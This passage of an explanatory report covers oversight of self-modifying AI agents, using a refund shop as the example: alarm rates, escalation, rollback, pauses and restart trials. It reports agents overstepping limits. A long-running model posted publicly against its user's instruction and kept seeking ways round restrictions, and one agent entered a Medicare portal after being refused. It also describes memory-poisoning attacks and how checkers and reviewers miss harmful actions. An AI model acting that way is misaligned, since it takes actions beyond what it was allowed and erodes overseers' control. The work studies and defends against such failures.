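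Neither company's post measures how often the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake. Anthropic's checker missed a much larger share of the cases in which Claude had really overstepped than of the synthetic leaks, which may be because a Claude model is unusually likely to accept Claude's own mistakes. But the two tests also involve different kinds of harm, which could explain the gap equally well.

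People can also miss the same dangers as an AI reviewer. In the tester study, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 137 of those 937, or 15%, but only six of the 116 that auto mode let through, or 5%. The commands that auto mode missed apparently looked harmless to people as well, although a few misleading commands shown many times could also produce this result. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

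A reviewer with different evidence would help the shop more. A program that looks up the parcel in the courier's system can reveal that the agent misread a code, whichever company made the model.

### How many alarms must a person read?

Suppose the refund agent takes about ten actions for each of its 1,000 daily requests, which makes 10,000 actions, and 1% of them are harmful. Let $N$ be the number of actions, $\pi$ the harmful share, $r$ the share of harmful actions that the checker flags, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags. The number of alarms is

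$$N\,[\pi r + (1-\pi) f].$$

With the published rates for auto mode's quick filter and for the full two-stage checker, the results are:

| | Quick filter | Full checker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged, of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| False alarms, from 9,900 harmless actions | 842 | 40 |
| Alarms to read | 935 | 123 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 10% | 68% |
| Time for each, with one supervisor on an eight-hour shift | 31 seconds | 3.9 minutes |

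If a proper review takes 12 minutes, as in the earlier cost example, one supervisor can do 40 a day. The shop would need more than 23 supervisors to review the quick filter's escalations and about three to review the full checker's. With the full checker and only one supervisor, 83 actions would still be undecided at the end of each day. The shop would have to hold those payments, let them through without review, or rush the reviews.

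When harm is rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If 0.1% of actions are harmful, the full checker raises about 48 alarms, of which eight are real. The supervisor has less to read but sees five false alarms for each real one, and may start to expect every alarm to be false.

A supervisor who reviews only the checker's alarms can't catch harmful actions that the checker missed. If the checker flags 83% of harmful actions and the supervisor recognises 85% of those, the shop stops $0.83 \times 0.85$, or about 71%, of all harmful actions. Of every 100 harmful actions, the checker misses 17 and the supervisor wrongly approves about 12.

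These figures assume that every alarm goes to a person. If the agent first retries after a denial, far fewer alarms do. In OpenAI's sample, only three questions reached the user. The shop could allow such retries when the agent has an alternative, such as asking the customer for a photograph. It should still log the denials, because an agent that changes itself may learn from them which requests get through.

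### When the agent raises the concern

An agent can also escalate on its own, without waiting for a checker to block it. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. That is a good sign, but Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Claude also classified the reasons for its stops. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of them, asked for clarification of a vague request in 13%, and sought approval before acting in only 11%.

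A concern needs to reach somebody who can act on it. *AURA* (2025), a framework for assessing the risks of agents, sends legal risks to the legal team, cyber risks to technical staff, and high risks to management. In the shop, a disputed refund can go to the supervisor on shift. If the agent notices that a supervisor has ordered refunds to a personal card, it has to report this to someone else.

The agent should also be able to rely on a pause while it waits for an answer. If the payment service holds a disputed refund until an authorised person answers, the agent doesn't have to choose between paying now and dropping the matter. The hold must cover only the disputed action, so that other customers don't wait, and the case should go to a second person if the first doesn't answer within, say, an hour.

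Self-change can weaken this channel. Customers who wait for a supervisor probably give lower ratings, so an agent that learns from ratings could learn to raise fewer concerns. The shop should prevent the agent from changing its instruction to raise concerns, and compare the number of concerns per 1,000 requests before and after each self-change. A sudden drop may mean that the agent has become more capable, or that it no longer raises concerns when it should.

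### Helping the supervisor give a better answer

Escalation requests can be clearer. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a review screen that restates what the user wanted and shows the combined effect of the pending action and earlier steps. Reviewers who used it decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions than reviewers who had the same evidence in a log, although the small sample makes the difference in approvals uncertain. On such a screen, the shop's supervisor would see "This is the fourth refund to this card in a month, $310 in total" above the request for $60.

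Adding the AI's explanations is less dependable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, which supports putting the photograph and the order record on the same screen.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists many further measures. Reviewers can record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them. Breaks and rotation limit fatigue, and regular work without AI maintains the skills that reviewing requires. Managers can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers. If the shop planted 60 false claims over a month and the supervisor caught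 51, the catch rate would be 85%, with a plausible range of about 74% to 92%. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results to judge staff.

### Is a person in the loop still workable?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents damages the abilities that oversight depends on. A person who only approves gets less practice at the work, loses track of what the agent is doing, and is least prepared when something rare goes wrong. Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem can reinforce itself, because if developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training will favour output that tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. The refund agent would face this problem if its notes recorded every approved refund as a good decision.

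They still want human oversight, with developers designing for the overseer's attention and employers protecting it through training, breaks and suitable incentives. Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, because these create friction without necessarily making anything safer. It wants people to be able to monitor an agent and intervene when it matters. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had generally chosen the mode themselves and a model graded the harm, so auto mode's checker may not explain the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review the actions when an agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

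Both sides therefore reject long series of approval requests. They differ over what happens to people once an AI reviewer handles the routine cases. Anthropic expects experienced users to keep watching and step in. Mitchell and colleagues expect watchers to lose the ability to do so. In reply to the hope that people will adapt, they argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions the person must authorise as they happen.

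The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for poor reviewing. It comes largely from older kinds of automation, self-reports and studies of tasks such as essay writing. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no worse at catching faults than other participants, but they observed each of their 36 participants only once. The participants who could do the work themselves were best at checking it, which supports one of Mitchell and colleagues' remedies. The shop could have each supervisor decide 20 refunds a week without seeing the agent's recommendation. This would maintain the supervisors' skill, provide new cases for measuring the agent's error rate, and show over a year whether the supervisors' judgement was getting worse.

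## What should happen after an alarm?

Suppose a supervisor at the refund shop decides 20 cases each week without the agent's recommendation. While doing so, she finds that the agent has refunded a parcel that was only late. Ten days ago, the agent wrongly noted that a courier's code for "delayed" means "lost". Since then, it has written an instruction to refund parcels with that code at once, built a tool that sorts claims by courier code, and shared the note with a second agent that reorders missing stock. The supervisor can block the next refund immediately, but the instruction, the tool and the second agent's copy of the note would remain.

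A full response has seven steps:

1. Pause or restrict the agent. The shop holds every claim with that courier code and switches off self-changes, so that the agent can't build anything more on the note.
2. Preserve the evidence. Staff copy the agent's notes, instructions, tools and logs before they edit any of them.
3. Find the change responsible.
4. Restore a version from before that change, or remove the change from the current version.
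5. Find and remove whatever the agent made from the change.
6. Notify the people affected, and any organisation whose systems the agent touched. This can start as soon as the shop knows who they are.
7. Decide what evidence would justify a restart, and wait for it.

Staff can find the responsible change faster if the shop has saved a version every night. With 90 versions, they can test the middle one on the late parcel. If that version makes the mistake, the cause is in the earlier half, and otherwise it is in the later half. Each test halves the range, so seven tests are enough, although staff should repeat each one because a model's answers vary.

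The visible mistake can also suggest the wrong cause. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which corrupted shared memory looked like a fault in the model. A shop that made this error might replace the model, but the new one would read the same note and could repeat the mistake.

Restoring the version from eleven days ago is fast, but it discards every good change made since. Removing only the note keeps those changes but leaves staff with more to check. If the harm is serious, the shop should restore the old version first and put the good changes through the acceptance gate again later. It also needs to test the restored agent with the current guardrail, which may have changed since.

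### Why stopping the agent doesn't repair it

Chen and colleagues distinguish three outcomes: blocking a harmful action, repairing the memory or rule behind it, and repairing whatever else the agent derived from that memory or rule. They describe an attack called SkillJack, in which agents turned planted records into reusable skills. After the researchers deleted the records, 80.0% of attacks through those skills still succeeded. In another attack study, EVOMAL, eight planted skills led agents to write between 31 and 64 similar ones, depending on the model. These figures come from deliberate attacks and may not apply to an honest mistake about a courier code. But an agent can copy an honest mistake too, and deleting the original note would leave the copies in place.

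Staff can't find every descendant by searching for the original words. The stock agent, for example, may have turned the note into a larger weekly order that doesn't mention the courier. Staff therefore need records of what the agent derived from what, and test requests that reveal the faulty behaviour. Chen and colleagues recommend that staff also list the places they couldn't inspect, because a repair covers only the descendants somebody has found.

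In a larger incident, the shop could estimate how many it had missed. Suppose a search of the records finds ten descendants and the test requests find eight, with six appearing in both searches. The shop has then found 12. If the two searches are independent, the estimated total is

$$\frac{10 \times 8}{6} \approx 13,$$

so about one is still missing. If both searches tend to miss the same well-hidden copies, the true number is higher.

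There is little research on whether such repairs work. Chen and colleagues reviewed 683 papers and compared 12 groups of evaluations in detail. None of the 12 directly tested restoring an agent to a safe state or verifying that a deletion had removed the unwanted influence, although a few offered partial evidence. None tested whether a user could challenge a repair and have it reopened. The comparison covers selected studies, so better evidence may exist elsewhere. Still, there is currently much more research on blocking an action than on cleaning up afterwards.

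### What rollback can't undo

A rollback restores an agent's software, but many of the agent's effects are outside that software. Wei and colleagues give the example of a robot that may already have injured someone before a rollback changes its future commands. Restoring a medical system can't recover a missed chance to treat a patient. A rollback by itself also doesn't give people the benefits an agent wrongly denied them or correct the records the agent damaged.

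The shop could restore its agent in a minute, but it has already paid for the late parcels and ordered stock it didn't need. To find the affected customers, it needs to know which decisions relied on the faulty note. Wei and colleagues recommend that public services record the rule version and evidence behind each decision, and a shop could do the same. If 50 claims a day carried the courier's code, staff would have to review 500 decisions from the ten days. Without those records, they might have to review all 10,000 requests.

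Rollback reverses only some effects, so Wei and colleagues also want authorisation checks and spending limits on consequential actions. The shop's cap on refunds is one such limit.

### When a pause does harm

If the shop pauses the whole agent, staff have to decide 1,000 requests a day. At 12 minutes each, that takes 200 hours, and most customers would wait a long time for money they are owed. If the shop holds only the 50 claims with the courier's code, staff can review them in ten hours and no other customers are affected. The narrow pause is better if staff are reasonably sure that the fault is confined to those claims. If they don't know what caused the fault, or if the agent has started sending out customers' addresses, they should pause the whole agent.

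In other settings, even a short pause can be dangerous. A hospital that uses an agent to sort emergency patients needs a trusted fallback or enough staff to take over before it switches the agent off.

An agent paused after sending a refund but before recording it may send the refund again when it restarts. AID-Guard, a method that Chen and colleagues describe, keeps the original approval reserved while the outcome is unknown and permits a second attempt only after confirming that the first had no effect. Its developers observed no duplicate effects in ten crash-recovery tests using the payment company Stripe. However, in a separate test on ordinary tasks, a strict version of the controls lowered the agents' performance by 35 to 44 percentage points.

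A broad pause can also delay the work that would make it safe to resume. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's response included pausing many of its computing jobs. It then restored a more limited way of running code and assessed each job before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Many jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and it prioritized moving safety and alignment work.

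### OpenAI restricts a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a single model earlier that year.

The model could work alone for very long periods, and around May OpenAI announced that the model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. While a limited group inside the company used it under monitoring, it took unwanted actions that the tests before deployment had missed. In one case, it published a result on a public website even though its user had told it to post only to an internal channel. Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way to continue.

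OpenAI paused access, but the post doesn't give the date or identify who noticed the problem. Before restoring access, the company wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs. It also built a monitor that follows a whole run and can pause it for the user to inspect, and it made long runs easier for users to examine.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old safeguards had, and OpenAI judged the missed actions to be of low severity. It restored limited access several weeks before it published the post on 20 July, so the public learned of the pause only after it had ended. By then OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards.

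Replaying past failures is a sensible condition for a restart because it tests whether the known problem is gone. It is weaker evidence about new problems. OpenAI also published no catch rates, and its severity ratings are questionable. One of the missed actions would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine, and it failed only because the command timed out. A shop that rated incidents this way might dismiss an attempted $10,000 refund because the payment service was offline.

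The published result shows that a rollback cannot undo effects that have already spread to other people's work. OpenAI quickly withdrew the upload, but other people working on the same public challenge had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one produced by an agent running Claude Opus 4.7. This did no obvious harm, since the upload described a better way to train a small language model. If it had contained customers' addresses, OpenAI would have had no way to retrieve every copy.

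### The Medicare portal

A second case shows how slowly an alarm can travel between organisations. An unreleased OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Most of the dates below come from government documents released on 23 November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

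| Date in eastern Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
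| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline at 6 pm | 88 |
| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers receive a briefing | 90 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it publicly | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

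(Some reports date the access to 18 June, which it still was in California.)

OpenAI discovered the access only because it was reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The agency operating the portal hadn't noticed anything. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

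The most avoidable delay was the 29 days or more between OpenAI's internal record and its email. Kwon told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the incident as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public and lay unread for almost 36 hours. If OpenAI had written on 12 August and the agency had responded at the same speed, the portal would have gone offline about four weeks earlier.

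Services Australia rated the incident low in impact, which was reasonable for the data involved but took little account of how the agent had behaved. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent got into the portal after being refused certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. An agent that ignores a refusal on a statistics site might do the same on a site with patient records. The refund shop should therefore escalate an incident if either the damage or the behaviour is serious.

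The agency's executives discussed the effect on users before taking the portal offline, and then began planning to retire it. The minister asked for the portal's data to move to a newer government platform, so the old portal may never restart.

OpenAI has also changed its procedures and now monitors models in real time during training tests, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC reports that, according to Kwon, this allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another incident within 48 hours. That is much faster, but it is one case and the company's own account. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI supports, and may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

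By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It could review past runs only because it had kept the records. The review covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age.

The cases of the long-running model, the Medicare agent and the agents in the Hugging Face incident are useful evidence of how organisations respond to an alarm, though nobody has shown that any of these systems went wrong because it had changed itself. Responding to an agent that changes itself would be harder, because the version that caused the harm might no longer exist by the time anyone looked for it.

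The shop can avoid some of these delays by keeping a named contact at each of its partners, including its courier and payment company. As with the supervisor, each contact needs a stand-in. The first message can be short, stating what the agent did, when, and what the shop doesn't yet know.

### When should the agent start again?

Passing a safety test straight after a repair is weak evidence that a self-optimising agent will stay fixed. If the agent misread the courier's code because the courier's messages are ambiguous, it may misread them again next month and write the same note. Chen and colleagues propose letting the agent resume changing itself for a stated number of updates, then repeating the same safety tests. If the failure returns, investigators should report whether they traced it to a surviving copy or don't know its origin.

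Such a trial may have to be long. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance each night of making the same mistake again. The chance that it does so at least once in 14 nights is

$$1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 51\%,$$

so a two-week trial would miss the problem about half the time. It would take 59 nights to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The shop can't keep customers waiting that long, but it can restart the agent in stages and keep running the test every night afterwards.

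In the first stage, the repaired agent drafts new decisions on the 500 affected claims, and staff compare them with the right answers. In the second, it handles live claims with its self-changes still switched off. This stage lasts until staff have checked 300 of its decisions without finding a mistake, the same record that could raise its level of autonomy. The shop switches self-changes back on only after that, with a fixed set of courier codes in the nightly test. If the agent misreads one, the shop holds those claims again and switches off self-changes until staff have found out why.

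Staff should write down the conditions for each stage before they see any results, because they will be tempted to accept a doubtful result as the queue of customers grows. They can also remove the original source of confusion by storing the courier's official list of codes where the agent can read it but can't edit it.
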